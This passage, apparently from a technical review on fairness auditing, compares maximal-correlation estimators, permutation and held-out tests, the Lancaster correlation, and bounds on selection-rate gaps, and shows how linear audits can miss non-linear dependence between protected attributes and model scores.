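Stocksieker and Pommeret (*SHGR*, NeurIPS 2025) also use neural networks, but they maximise Spearman's rank correlation between the outputs instead of Pearson's. Because Spearman's correlation uses only the ranks of the outputs, a single extreme output can't create a high correlation the way it can with Pearson's. Ranking isn't differentiable, so they train with a smooth approximation of the ranks.

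The rank correlation is a slightly different quantity from ρ. For jointly normal variables with r = 0.5, ρ is 0.5, but the rank correlation is (6/π) arcsin(0.25), or about 0.48.

Stocksieker and Pommeret's most relevant test for auditors used independent data, on which a good estimator should stay near zero. SHGR did, while several other estimators falsely indicated dependence. Adding extreme values to the independent data inflated the estimates from ACE, the paired networks, the polynomials and Pearson's coefficient, but SHGR's again stayed low. Some of SHGR's advantage may come from a separate rule in the method, which sets any correlation that fails a significance test to zero.

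Their tests on noisy data are less informative. They treat the estimator that gives the highest correlation as the most robust, and they measure error against the value before they added noise. But noise lowers the true correlation, so an estimate that stays high may be wrong.

### Three estimates for one model

These differences can decide whether a model passes an audit. Grari and colleagues trained a network to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities, with the share of residents from one ethnic group as the protected attribute. They trained one version normally and another with a penalty on the paired-network estimate, and measured both on test communities. Averaged over five random splits, the results were:

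| Estimator | Ordinary network | Fairness-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Paired neural networks | 0.732 | 0.356 |
| Random sine waves | 0.731 | 0.171 |
| Kernel density | 0.525 | 0.097 |

The largest estimate for the fairness-trained model is more than three times the smallest. With a limit of 0.2, an auditor would fail the model on one estimate and pass it on the other two. The penalty appears to have removed half of the correlation on the first measure and about four fifths on the last.

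It isn't clear which figure is closest to the truth. Each test set had only about 400 communities, and with so few, the estimate from a 10 by 10 table would average about 0.26 even if the prediction and the protected attribute were independent. Much of the 0.356 from a flexible estimator fitted to the test communities could therefore be noise, while blurring could have lowered the kernel estimate of 0.097. Grari and colleagues write that none of these measures is fully reliable. They also split the test communities into 50 groups by the protected attribute and compared each group's average prediction with the overall average. This check avoids the search over functions, but it detects only differences in averages, and each group had only about eight communities.

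Lee and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared their fairness penalty with Mary and colleagues' on the same data. Their penalty did no better when they measured dependence by maximal correlation, but modestly better when they used mutual information.

### Held-out evaluation

An auditor with one data set can imitate Giuliani's check on fresh data by splitting the sample:

1. Divide the people at random into two halves.
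2. Find f and g on the first half, using any of the estimators that produce explicit functions.
3. Apply those functions unchanged to the second half, and calculate the ordinary Pearson correlation between f(S) and g(T).
4. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two correlations.

The auditor fixes the functions used in step 3 before looking at the second half, so under independence the correlation averages roughly zero. With 500 people in each half, its standard deviation is about 0.045. A negative correlation means the pattern from the first half reversed in the second, and the auditor should keep the minus sign when averaging.

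Held-out correlations tend to underestimate ρ, because no fixed pair of functions can have a population correlation above ρ, and functions fitted to half the data usually fall short of the optimum. A held-out correlation is therefore best read as an estimate of a lower bound on ρ. For a claim that a linear audit missed some dependence, underestimating ρ is safer than overestimating it.

### Permutation tests

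A permutation test asks whether an estimate is larger than independence would produce. The auditor shuffles the attribute column, which breaks any link with the scores but leaves both columns' values as they were, and then reruns the estimator. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that give a higher estimate) / (B + 1).

Holzmann and Klar use 999 shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The auditor can also average the estimates over the shuffles to find what estimate to expect under independence for this sample, given its ties and group sizes.

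In a permutation test, each shuffle must repeat the whole search for f and g. Stocksieker and Pommeret instead apply the standard test for Spearman's coefficient to the transformed data, which treats the transformations as if they had been chosen in advance. This can make the p-value far too small. A 10 by 10 table of 1,000 independent pairs typically gives an estimate of 0.17, and a standard test for a Pearson correlation of that size would give a p-value below one in a million. Stocksieker and Pommeret also mention a permutation test, but 999 refits could take a long time with neural networks.

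A low p-value is evidence of dependence, but it doesn't show that a linear audit missed any. If premiums rise in a straight line with age, a permutation test of maximal correlation will reject independence, but so will a test of r.

### The Lancaster correlation

Holzmann and Klar avoid most of the search. Their Lancaster correlation compares only two pairs of functions, the variables themselves and their squares, and takes the larger correlation in absolute value. The linear version standardises both variables first. The rank version works as follows:

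1. Rank the n people by age, and divide each rank by n + 1.
2. Replace each result with its normal score, the value below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability. With 999 people, the person ranked 500th gets 0 and the person ranked 975th gets 1.96.
3. Do the same for the model's scores.
4. Calculate the Pearson correlation between the two sets of normal scores, and the Pearson correlation between their squares.
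5. Report the larger of the two absolute values.

The rank version gives the same answer whether credit limits are in dollars or logarithms. It also works with very large values, whereas the theory behind the linear version's intervals requires finite eighth moments. Comparing only these two correlations gives ρ for Lancaster distributions with normal margins, and a lower bound on ρ otherwise.

The bound can be well below ρ. For T = S² with S uniform on [−1, 1], the linear version gives 0.60, although ρ is 1. The best transformation squares S and leaves T unchanged, but the Lancaster correlation squares both variables or neither. The method also doesn't suit an attribute with two equally large groups, because the standardised attribute is then −1 or 1 and its square is always 1.

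With this restriction, auditors can compute confidence intervals, which are not readily available for maximal correlation itself. The basic 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Auditors can estimate the standard error with a bootstrap, which resamples the people with replacement many times and measures how much the two correlations vary. When the two correlations are about equally strong, taking the larger one biases the estimate upwards, so Holzmann and Klar also give a conservative interval whose left end is lower.

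In Holzmann and Klar's simulations with 200 observations, the basic intervals contained the true Lancaster correlation about 95% of the time for most distributions, but only about 85% of the time for independent normal variables. The conservative intervals, which they generally recommend, raised that to 93% or 94%, but reached only 88% to 90% for some heavy-tailed distributions. The intervals are also so wide that an audit of 200 people could hardly distinguish a small problem from a serious one. For an equal mixture of correlations −1/2 and 1/2, where the true value is 0.25, they were about a third of a unit long on average.

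An auditor can test for independence without shuffling by checking whether the rank version exceeds 2.24/√n. When the variables are continuous and independent and the sample is large, this happens only 5% of the time. With 1,000 people, the threshold is 0.071.

### Simulations against other measures of dependence

Holzmann and Klar compared their coefficient with several measures that test for dependence without estimating ρ. Three of them are common:

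- **Distance correlation** takes every pair of people and compares how far apart they are in age with how far apart they are in score, after adjusting for each person's average distance from the others. In the population it is zero only under independence.
- **The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC)** does much the same with similarities instead of distances. It usually measures similarity with a bell curve, so that only people with fairly close values count as similar.
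- **Chatterjee's coefficient** sorts people by age and adds up the jumps in score rank from each person to the next. If age determines the score through a reasonably smooth curve, neighbours have similar scores and the coefficient is close to 1. It is close to 0 under independence.

With single samples of 10,000 points, some of the estimates were:

| Distribution | True ρ | Pearson | Lancaster, linear | Lancaster, rank | ACE | Distance correlation | Chatterjee |
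|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, r = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 0.256 | 0.055 |
| Mixture, half negative | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.062 | 0.005 |
| Mixture, one third negative | 0.25 | 0.154 | 0.237 | 0.238 | 0.155 | 0.147 | 0.014 |

The last two columns are on different scales from Pearson correlation. In the normal sample, Chatterjee's coefficient is only 0.055, while the Pearson correlation is 0.290. So an auditor can't subtract r from either coefficient to find how much dependence a linear audit missed. Both coefficients are still useful for testing independence.

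For such tests, what matters is power, the share of samples in which a test correctly detects dependence. With 100 observations and 10,000 repetitions, Holzmann and Klar found:

| Distribution | Pearson | Lancaster, linear | Lancaster, rank | ACE | Distance correlation | HSIC | Chatterjee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, r = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Mixture, half negative | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
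| Uniform disc | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Noisier quadratic curve | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All the tests wrongly rejected independence in about 5% of independent samples, so a power of 0.05 is no better than chance. On the disc, distance correlation did no better than chance, while the linear Lancaster test detected the dependence in 92% of samples. On the quadratic curve, where the score was S² plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, distance correlation detected the dependence in every sample, but the Lancaster tests missed it in more than a third.

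The results depend on which kind of dependence each test measures. The correlation of squares detects changes in spread, which the disc and the mixture produce. The quadratic curve changes the average score, which the other tests detect easily. ACE can in principle detect both kinds of dependence, but its wider search also produces higher estimates on shuffled data, so real dependence has to be stronger to be detected.

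Both kinds of dependence can occur in an audit. An insurer that charges the young and the old more produces something like the quadratic curve, while a hiring model that gives the young and the old more extreme scores in both directions produces something like the mixture. No test in these simulations was best for both, so it makes sense to choose two tests in advance and correct for running both, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.025 from at least one of them.

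The estimates can differ in a modest sample, as in Holzmann and Klar's example with real data. For 248 male full professors at a US college, the Pearson correlation between years of service and salary was −0.07 (p = 0.27). The rank version of the Lancaster correlation was 0.28 and the ACE estimate was 0.46, both with p-values below 0.001. The evidence for dependence is strong, but the size of the dependence is uncertain because ACE may have overfitted and the Lancaster correlation may have missed some of it.

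### A procedure for auditors

An auditor who wants to know whether a linear audit missed something could proceed as follows:

1. **Check whether a search is necessary.** For a yes/no decision and two groups, |r| is already the maximal correlation. If only one variable has two values, that variable needs no transformation, which reduces the bias.
2. **Report r with its confidence interval, and plot the scores.** Plot both the average and the spread of the scores against the attribute. Many large gaps will be visible at this stage.
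3. **Fix the method before looking at the results.** Polynomials of degree 3 are a reasonable default for two continuous variables, and a table of categories for unordered groups. With fewer than a few thousand people, a 10 by 10 table is too fine. If the developer trained the model against a particular estimator, use a different one. As Giuliani warns, a model may learn to move the dependence to where the training estimator can't detect it.
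4. **Test for dependence by shuffling.** Refit everything on each of 999 shuffles, and publish the average shuffled estimate next to the real one. Add the rank version of the Lancaster correlation as a second test if both variables are continuous.
5. **Estimate the size on held-out people.** Calculate |r| on the same people, and bootstrap the difference between the two. If the interval for the difference includes zero, the data don't show that the linear audit missed anything.
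6. **Plot the fitted transformations and describe them in words.** "Applicants under 25 and over 70 get lower scores" is a finding that a company can check and respond to. If the functions jump erratically, reduce the degree or the number of bins and repeat the analysis, preferably on new data.
7. **Repeat the size estimate with a second estimator.** If the two disagree as widely as those for the crime model, report both figures and don't base a pass or fail on either one.

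For separation, the auditor repeats these steps within each group of people who had the same true outcome. These groups are smaller than the full sample, so the bias under independence is larger. If 100 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, the estimated maximal correlation among the defaulters would average about 0.25 even with degree-3 polynomials when the score and the attribute are independent.

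## How much linear audits miss on data, and in models trained to pass them

Measuring what a linear audit misses requires both the absolute Pearson correlation |r| and an estimate of the maximal correlation ρ from the same data. Few studies publish both, and those that do mostly report them for a protected attribute and a real outcome, such as income, rather than a model's score.

### A simulated home insurer

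Grari and colleagues built an example in which a linear audit fails completely. The cost of an imaginary household insurance policy depends on the number of rooms, the floor area and the age of the building, and not directly on the policyholder's age. But floor area varies with the policyholder's age along a curve, which they chose so that the Pearson correlation between the two is 0.00.

An ordinary neural network trained to predict the cost also produces prices that follow a curve in the policyholder's age, yet their Pearson correlation with age is close to 0. The network produced this curve just by learning that larger homes cost more to insure, without being trained to treat ages differently.

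Three networks were trained with fairness penalties, with a target maximal correlation of about 0.05. Their average price was close to €226 at every age, and their squared error was only about 10% higher. Grari and colleagues don't give ρ for the ordinary network's prices, so the simulation shows that training can produce a gap but not how large the gap is.

They do report a maximal correlation of 0.61 for the ordinary network, but it is between age and the network's errors, not its prices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network seems to have fitted the costs poorly. If it had predicted the average cost correctly for every home, its errors would average zero at every age, but the average errors follow a curve. There is also no Pearson correlation for the errors to compare with the 0.61.

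The exact cancellation is artificial, but floor area could well rise and then fall with age among real customers, because many people move to larger homes when they have children and to smaller ones later.

### Professors' salaries and Bitcoin returns

The professors' salaries that Holzmann and Klar compared with years of service are real data, and their Pearson correlation of −0.07 would pass almost any linear audit. Results for the two halves of the faculty show where some of the dependence went:

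| Professors | People | Pearson | Lancaster, rank | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 248 | −0.07 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Theoretical disciplines | 123 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Applied disciplines | 125 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

Longer service goes with lower pay in the theoretical disciplines and higher pay in the applied ones, though only the correlation for the theoretical disciplines is significant at the 5% level. The two patterns partly cancel when the disciplines are pooled. An auditor could find this much with two Pearson correlations, one for each group, and no transformations.

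The Lancaster correlation has two parts, the correlation between normal scores and the correlation between their squares. The first is usually close to Spearman's, which is −0.08 here, so the 0.28 almost certainly comes from the second. Salaries therefore probably vary more at some lengths of service than at others.

The Pearson correlation fell short by 0.21 measured against the Lancaster correlation and by 0.39 measured against ACE. Such different results suggest that the sample may be too small for a precise estimate. In the applied disciplines, the permutation test for ACE gave a p-value of 0.024, so about one shuffle in forty produced an estimate above 0.43. With 125 people, an ACE estimate of 0.43 is therefore compatible with a much smaller ρ. The Lancaster correlation could instead be too low. Holzmann and Klar didn't check either estimate on held-out professors.

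Their other example has nothing to do with fairness but shows how the two estimators behave as the sample grows. They compared Bitcoin's return in each hour with its return in the hour before:

| Period | Hours | Pearson | Lancaster, rank | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 744 | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| First half of 2021 | 4,344 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| May 2018 to October 2021 | 30,264 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

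Large price moves tend to follow other large moves, but in either direction, so r stays near zero. Over the full period, the two estimators agree, and noise contributes little to either. The gap of 0.26 is therefore much better established than the gap for the professors. On the single month, ACE is nearly twice the Lancaster correlation. Some of that difference could reflect a change in how the market behaved, but ACE would also be higher if it picks up more noise from a small sample.

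### Income, poverty and crime

Giuliani and Lombardi estimated ρ on three larger data sets with every combination of polynomial degrees from 1 to 7. The estimate is |r| when both degrees are 1, and it is highest when both are 7. They published the results as shaded grids without printed values, so the figures below come from the marked ends of the colour scales, and the true range could be slightly wider.

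| Data | Attribute and outcome | Absolute Pearson | Highest estimate | Ratio of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Income and child poverty, by census tract | 0.70 | 0.80 | 77% |
| Communities | Share of white residents and violent crime | 0.68 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Adult | Age and earning over $50,000 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 66% |

The last column divides r² by the square of the highest estimate. A straight line captures nearly all the dependence that the polynomials detect on Communities, and about two thirds of it on Adult.

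Chance explains little of these increases. With degree-7 polynomials and the 1,994 communities, noise would typically add only about 0.002 to an estimate near 0.7. The other two data sets have tens of thousands of rows, so noise should add little there too.

The gaps come from fairly gentle curves. Giuliani judged that the estimates stop improving noticeably at degree 2 for income and 3 for poverty on Census, and at degree 3 for race and 2 for crime on Communities. On Adult, degree 2 for age is enough. The outcome is yes or no, so transforming it gains nothing, and a parabola in age fits the way earnings rise through a career and then fall. On Census, child poverty can't drop below zero, so it probably falls steeply as income rises from a low level and then flattens out. A rank correlation would pick up most of a curve like that.

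A linear audit would have detected dependence in all three cases, because an auditor who found a correlation of 0.26, let alone 0.70, would not conclude that the two variables were independent. The gap would only lead the auditor to underestimate the dependence. Of the real data about people, only the professors' salaries have an r so close to zero that an auditor might conclude there was no dependence.

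These pairs aren't typical either, because Giuliani chose as each protected attribute the sensitive continuous variable most strongly related to the outcome, as measured by the polynomial estimate. Weaker pairs could have larger or smaller gaps.

### From outcomes to scores

None of these correlations involves a model's score, but they give some idea of what an audit of a score would find. Suppose a model uses age as an input and predicts the correct average outcome for people with the same inputs. Then the average score at each age equals the average outcome at that age, so an auditor would plot the same curve for both. But scores have a smaller standard deviation than outcomes, because they leave out whatever the inputs can't predict.

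Both r and the correlation ratio η have the score's standard deviation in the denominator, so both rise by the same factor when it shrinks. On Adult the outcome is yes or no, so η equals ρ, at about 0.32. If a model explained 40% of the variance in the outcome, its predicted probabilities would have r = 0.26/√0.4 = 0.41 and η = 0.32/√0.4 = 0.51. The gap between r and ρ would grow from 0.06 to at least 0.10, since ρ can't be smaller than η. Linear correlation would still account for two thirds of the variance that age explains.

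This reasoning applies only to accurate models and only to dependence in the average score. It fails if the developer has altered the model to reduce its correlation with age.

### How many data sets, and how many audits

Four real data sets about people can be used to estimate the gap. It is about 0.03 to 0.10 in Census, Communities and Adult, and somewhere between 0.2 and 0.4, with a lot of uncertainty, in the professors' salaries. All four compare an attribute with a real outcome. No real data set here has both coefficients for a model's scores.

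The closest evidence is an experiment in which Grari and colleagues predicted claim costs for 36,311 French motor insurance policies, with the driver's age as the protected attribute. The ordinary network's predictions had an estimated maximal correlation with age of 0.20 by two methods and 0.18 by a third. With more than 7,000 policies in each test set, noise alone is unlikely to explain this. But they did not report the Pearson correlation for these predictions, so the dependence could be entirely linear or hardly linear at all.

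No published audit of a deployed system appears to report both maximal correlation and Pearson correlation. The audit of car insurance in Washington, DC, reported differences in average premium, although the regulator had data on individual premiums and inferred race, which is enough to estimate ρ too. Any claim about how much dependence linear audits of deployed systems typically miss is extrapolated from other kinds of data.

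### Models that pass by construction

The gap could be larger in models whose developers have deliberately removed linear correlation. There are two common ways to do so. One is to add a penalty or constraint to training, as Zafar and colleagues did with the covariance between the attribute and a person's distance from the decision boundary. The other is to clean the inputs before training. For each input X, the developer computes

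X′ = X − b(S − E[S]), where b = Cov(X, S)/Var(S),

and trains the model on X′ in place of X. The subtraction removes the part of X that a straight line in S predicts, so X′ has zero covariance with S. Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, offers a preprocessing tool called CorrelationRemover that works this way.

If the model is a weighted sum of the cleaned inputs, its score also has zero covariance with S, so a linear audit on the training data will find r = 0 whatever the weights are.

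This cleaning would change nothing for the simulated home insurer. Floor area already has zero correlation with the policyholder's age, so b = 0 and X′ = X, and the model would still produce the same curve in age.

Giuliani plots what happens when the dependence is a mixture of straight and curved. The simulated scores are

T = 4 sin(S) + S² + noise,

with S spread evenly between −π and π. Removing only the linear part tilts the cloud of points until the best line through it is flat, and leaves its shape almost unchanged. The size of the effect follows from the formula. Before the adjustment r is about 0.5, and S explains about 90% of the variance in the scores. Afterwards r is 0, and S still explains about 85%. An auditor who tracked r would report that the developer had solved the problem. In Giuliani's plots, removing dependence up to degree 2 also takes out the parabola, and going up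 to degree 3 removes nearly everything, because a cubic follows this stretch of the sine curve closely.

With two groups, cleaning makes the average of each input equal in both groups but leaves differences in spread. For example, a cleaned input might be normally distributed with mean 0 in two equally large groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 2 in the other. A linear model that uses only this input reproduces the earlier case, where r is 0 and ρ is about 0.40.

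With more flexible models, cleaned inputs don't even guarantee that the score will pass a linear audit. A neural network or a decision tree could learn a score close to the square of that input. The score would average 1 in one group and 4 in the other, which gives r = 0.34. A linear audit would catch this in the finished score but not in the inputs. The same can happen, usually more mildly, with logistic regression. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, but its predicted probabilities are a curved function of the log-odds, so they can be correlated with the attribute even when the log-odds are not.

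### The 2019 comparison of penalties

In an early comparison, Baharlouei and colleagues trained logistic regression models with a penalty on Pearson correlation, on the kernel measure HSIC, or on maximal correlation, and varied the strength of each penalty. The three data sets were German Credit (1,000 bank customers, classed as good or bad risks), Bank (about 45,000 people whom a Portuguese bank had contacted about a term deposit) and Adult.

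For attributes with two values, the fairness measure was the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher one, so 100% means equal rates. Without a penalty, the ratio was 71% between marital-status groups on Bank. On Adult, it was 31% between men and women, even with gender removed from the inputs.

The maximal-correlation penalty reduced accuracy less at a given level of fairness. On Bank and Adult, the Pearson and HSIC penalties usually couldn't raise the ratio beyond a certain limit, however strong they were. Baharlouei and colleagues attributed this limit to non-linear dependence.

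That explanation can't be complete. With two groups and a yes/no decision, |r| and ρ are equal, so penalising one is the same as penalising the other. If the results differ, the two penalties must have acted on different quantities.

The formulas suggest which ones. Baharlouei and colleagues estimate each group's acceptance rate by averaging the predicted probabilities of its members. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' average probabilities, A the average over everyone, and p and q the group shares. Their penalty is then

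ρ² = pqΔ² / (A(1 − A)).

This is a rescaled difference in means, so with two groups the maximal-correlation penalty is itself a linear measure. The Pearson penalty, as they describe it from Zafar and colleagues' work, instead decorrelates the attribute from the decision boundary, which in logistic regression means the log-odds.

A Pearson penalty on log-odds can be satisfied even when the groups' average predicted probabilities differ. If one group has log-odds of −1 and 1, and another has −4, 2 and 2, both average zero, so the penalty is satisfied. But the average predicted probabilities are 50% and 59%, and the acceptance rates differ too, as in the earlier example of Zafar and colleagues' constraint. A penalty on the probabilities would keep pushing the two averages together. So the benefit in the experiment probably comes from penalising a quantity close to the one that the fairness measure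 uses, rather than from non-linear transformations.

The remaining two plots are better evidence for a real gap. Each combines two protected attributes: gender and marital status on German Credit, and gender and race on Adult. This creates more than two groups, so r can miss differences in acceptance rates that ρ detects. Baharlouei and colleagues found that beyond some point, stronger Pearson and HSIC penalties no longer reduced the largest difference in acceptance rates between groups. But they report neither r nor ρ for the trained models, and the Pearson penalty may again have acted on the log-odds, so the plots are consistent with a gap but don't show its size.

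### Newer penalties

More recent work compares different penalties and has much the same limitation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, tested five penalties on neural networks that make yes/no predictions for two groups. One of them is the plain difference between the groups' average predictions, which is the linear penalty. Their own proposal compares the whole distribution of predictions. If a(t) and b(t) are the densities of the predictions in the two groups, the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence is

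D = −log [ (∫ a(t) b(t) dt)² / (∫ a(t)² dt × ∫ b(t)² dt) ].

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the fraction is at most 1 and equals 1 only when the two densities are the same, so D is zero only under demographic parity. For the two normal groups with standard deviations of 1 and 2, the fraction is 0.8 and D is 0.22, but the linear penalty is zero.

The table shows the gap between groups in positive predictions, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs. ACS-I is a data set from a US census survey.

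| Data and attribute | No penalty | Difference in means | Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 16.52 | 1.29 | 2.42 |
| Adult, race | 13.47 | 2.45 | 2.16 |
| COMPAS, gender | 13.22 | 5.78 | 1.30 |
| COMPAS, race | 17.24 | 8.70 | 1.79 |
| ACS-I, gender | 10.26 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| ACS-I, race | 10.06 | 0.56 | 0.81 |

On Adult and ACS-I, the two penalties do about equally well, with differences not much larger than the variation between runs. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty is clearly better only on COMPAS, at about the same accuracy.

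How Liu and colleagues calculated the gap determines whether the COMPAS rows show dependence that the linear penalty missed. They define the gap from predicted probabilities but say that researchers sometimes calculate it after converting the predictions to yes or no. If the table uses probabilities, the gap is the quantity that the linear penalty is meant to shrink. A remaining gap of 5.78 points would then mean that the penalty was too weak, or that its effect didn't carry over to new people. If the table uses yes/no decisions, the average probabilities could be equal while the decisions differ, and the linear penalty would miss that difference. COMPAS has only 6,172 people, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its small size may make fairness harder to achieve there.

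On Adult with gender, the linear penalty more than doubled the gap in true-positive rates, which is part of separation, from 8.4 points to about 20. The Cauchy–Schwarz penalty cut the gap by 73%. Three other non-linear penalties widened it by 48% to 119%, so linearity is not clearly the cause. All of these penalties aim at demographic parity or something close to it, and moving a model towards demographic parity can move it away from separation.

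Giuliani and Lombardi penalised maximal correlation directly. They set a limit τ on the polynomial estimate, with degree 5 for both variables, and trained neural networks to minimise

prediction loss + λ × max(0, estimate − τ).

The penalty is zero while the estimate stays within the limit. When the estimate exceeds the limit, the training procedure raises λ until the estimate falls back within it. The table gives averages over five splits of the data. For Census and Communities, accuracy is the share of variance explained. For Adult, it is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

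| Data | Limit | Held-out accuracy, no limit | Held-out accuracy, with limit | Estimate, training data | Estimate, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Communities | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Adult | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The limit makes predictions much worse on Census, which is not surprising because the model has to predict child poverty while its predictions stay only weakly related to income. On Adult, predictions get only slightly worse.

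On Communities, the models met the limit in training but exceeded it on held-out data. The gap was larger with the paired-network penalty, from 0.30 in training to 0.46 on held-out communities. Noise accounts for part of the excess, since each held-out set had only about 400 communities. Even so, a developer's training figures are clearly a poor substitute for an audit on new people.

In the same experiments, Giuliani also checked a related binary attribute that the penalty didn't include. On Communities, limiting the dependence between predicted crime and the share of white residents also cut the gap in average predictions between two racial categories of community from 0.26 to 0.08 on held-out data. So the penalty reduced an ordinary difference in means, even though it targets a broader kind of dependence.

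Giuliani and Lombardi compared their penalty only with other estimates of maximal correlation, so these experiments lack a linear control. Using degree 1 for both variables would provide one, because the penalty then becomes a penalty on |r| and the rest of the training could stay the same. Training one model with degree 1 and another with degree 5 at the same limit, then estimating ρ for both on held-out people, would show how much dependence remains when a developer trains a model to pass a linear audit.

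## What a coefficient implies for selection rates, and when maximal correlation exaggerates

Whether a maximal correlation of 0.2 matters depends on the decisions people make with the score. Unlike Pearson correlation, maximal correlation puts an upper limit on how much those decisions can differ between groups. But the limit is often far above the real difference, and sometimes it is useless.

### From a coefficient to a selection-rate gap

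Take any group defined by the protected attribute, such as people over 60 or people under 25, and any rule that selects people using only their scores. Let a be the group's share of the population and b the share of people the rule selects. Write p₁ for the selection rate in the group and p₀ for the rate among everyone else.

Code group membership G and selection D as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Their covariance is ap₁ − ab. Since b = ap₁ + (1 − a)p₀, this equals a(1 − a)(p₁ − p₀). Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

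corr(G, D) = (p₁ − p₀) √(a(1 − a) / (b(1 − b))).

G is a function of the attribute and D is a function of the score, so this correlation can't exceed ρ in absolute value. Therefore

|p₁ − p₀| ≤ ρ √(b(1 − b) / (a(1 − a))).

If ρ = 0.2, the two groups are equal in size and 10% of people are selected, the square root is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and the gap is at most 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The selection rates could then be 4% and 16%, so one group could be selected at four times the rate of the other even though the coefficient seems small.

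The bound is weaker for small groups. If the group makes up 10% of the population and the rule again selects 10%, a ρ of 0.2 allows a gap of 20 points. But a rule that selects nobody from the group creates a gap of only 11 points, because the other 90% then have a selection rate of 11%. ρ would have to be below 0.11 to rule out complete exclusion.

For separation, the same formula applies among people with the same true outcome. For example, among borrowers who would repay, it limits the difference in approval rates, which is the gap in true-positive rates.

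Pearson correlation gives no guarantee of this kind. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while in an equally large group 99% of people score 1 and 1% score −99. Both groups average 0, so r = 0, yet a cutoff of 0.5 selects 99% of the second group and nobody from the first. Making the low scorers rarer, and their score low enough to keep the average at 0, brings the gap arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points.

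To use the guarantee, an auditor needs an upper limit on ρ. A held-out correlation tends to be too low to serve as one. The chi-square bound from a table of age bands and score bands is safer, but it is still subject to sampling error and covers only groups and rules made up of whole bands.

### How close cutoffs come to the bound

The bound is exact for a yes/no decision and two groups. Slack appears when an auditor calculates ρ from a detailed score or attribute and then applies it to a rule that only selects or rejects. Some of the earlier examples show how much slack there can be:

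| Case | ρ | Largest gap allowed, points | Actual gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's middle age band against the other two | 0.289 | 30 | 30 |
| Three age bands and three score levels: high scorers selected, oldest band against the rest | 0.4 | 40 | 25 |
| Jointly normal age and score: top half selected, older half against younger | 0.2 | 20 | 12.8 |
| The same, top tenth selected | 0.2 | 12 | 5.6 |

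The lender reaches the bound because its optimal transformations have only two values each, so turning them into a group and a decision loses no information. With jointly normal variables, the optimal transformations are linear, and a cutoff discards much of the information in them. The selection rates in the last row are 7.2% and 12.8%, which is less than half the gap the bound allows but still a large difference in people's chances.

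*Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints*, by Drach, Berg and colleagues (2026), deals with this loss in general. Their binary maximal correlation, ρ_b, is the largest correlation possible when both functions must take exactly two values. In an audit, one function is a split of people into two groups by the attribute, and the other is an accept-or-reject rule that uses the score. Replacing ρ with ρ_b in the selection-rate bound gives a tighter limit that still holds for every group and every rule.

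ρ_b can be hard to calculate. Ages from 18 to 80, for example, can be split into two groups in more than four quintillion ways. Most auditors care about far fewer splits, such as unbroken age ranges and simple cutoffs. Only 2,015 unbroken ranges leave out at least one age, so a computer can quickly check them all at a hundred cutoffs. The largest of these roughly 200,000 sample gaps will be partly due to chance, so the auditor should repeat the whole search on shuffled data.

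Drach and colleagues prove upper limits that avoid the search. Suppose one function may have only M values and the other is unrestricted. Then, for a single pair of variables, their result implies

(best correlation)² ≤ ρ² − (ρ² − σ*²) D_M.

Here D_M is the mean squared error left after rounding the optimal transformation to the best M values, and σ* is the larger of ρ² and the third singular value σ₃. For the lender, D₂ is zero, so the limit is the full ρ. If the optimal transformation is normally distributed, rounding it to two values leaves an error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, so the limit is lower.

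When both functions have two values and the variables are jointly normal with a positive correlation ρ, their limit is

ρ_b ≤ (2/π)ρ + (1 − 2/π)ρ².

At ρ = 0.2 the limit is 0.142. The exact value, which they credit to earlier work by Borell, is (2/π) arcsin ρ, or 0.128. Splitting both variables at their averages reaches this value, as in the table's third row. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is 0.409 and the exact value is 0.333.

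These limits apply to functions of one person's attribute and score, and to functions of many independent people's attributes and scores taken together. They hold for groups and selected shares of any size. But the results are all upper limits, so they don't establish how large a gap some rule must produce.

There is a lower limit too, which Witsenhausen proved in 1975. Kamath, Kumar and Manurangsi (2026), in *When Majority Fails*, state it as

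(2/π) arcsin ρ ≤ ρ* ≤ ρ,

where ρ* is the largest average product of two functions that have mean 0 and values between −1 and 1. One can read such a function as a yes/no answer, possibly with a lottery, that comes out yes half the time. The catch is that each function may use a batch of any number of independent people. One function sees all their attributes, and the other sees all their scores. So the theorem does not guarantee that a rule for judging one applicant at a time will produce a gap of any particular size.

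### A rare coincidence can push the value to 1

Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is over 100 years old. The model gives a score of 0 to everyone over 100 and to nobody else, perhaps because the software can't read a three-digit age. Score and age are independent for all other applicants, but ρ is still 1, for the same reason as with the insurer that refuses to quote for anyone over 80.

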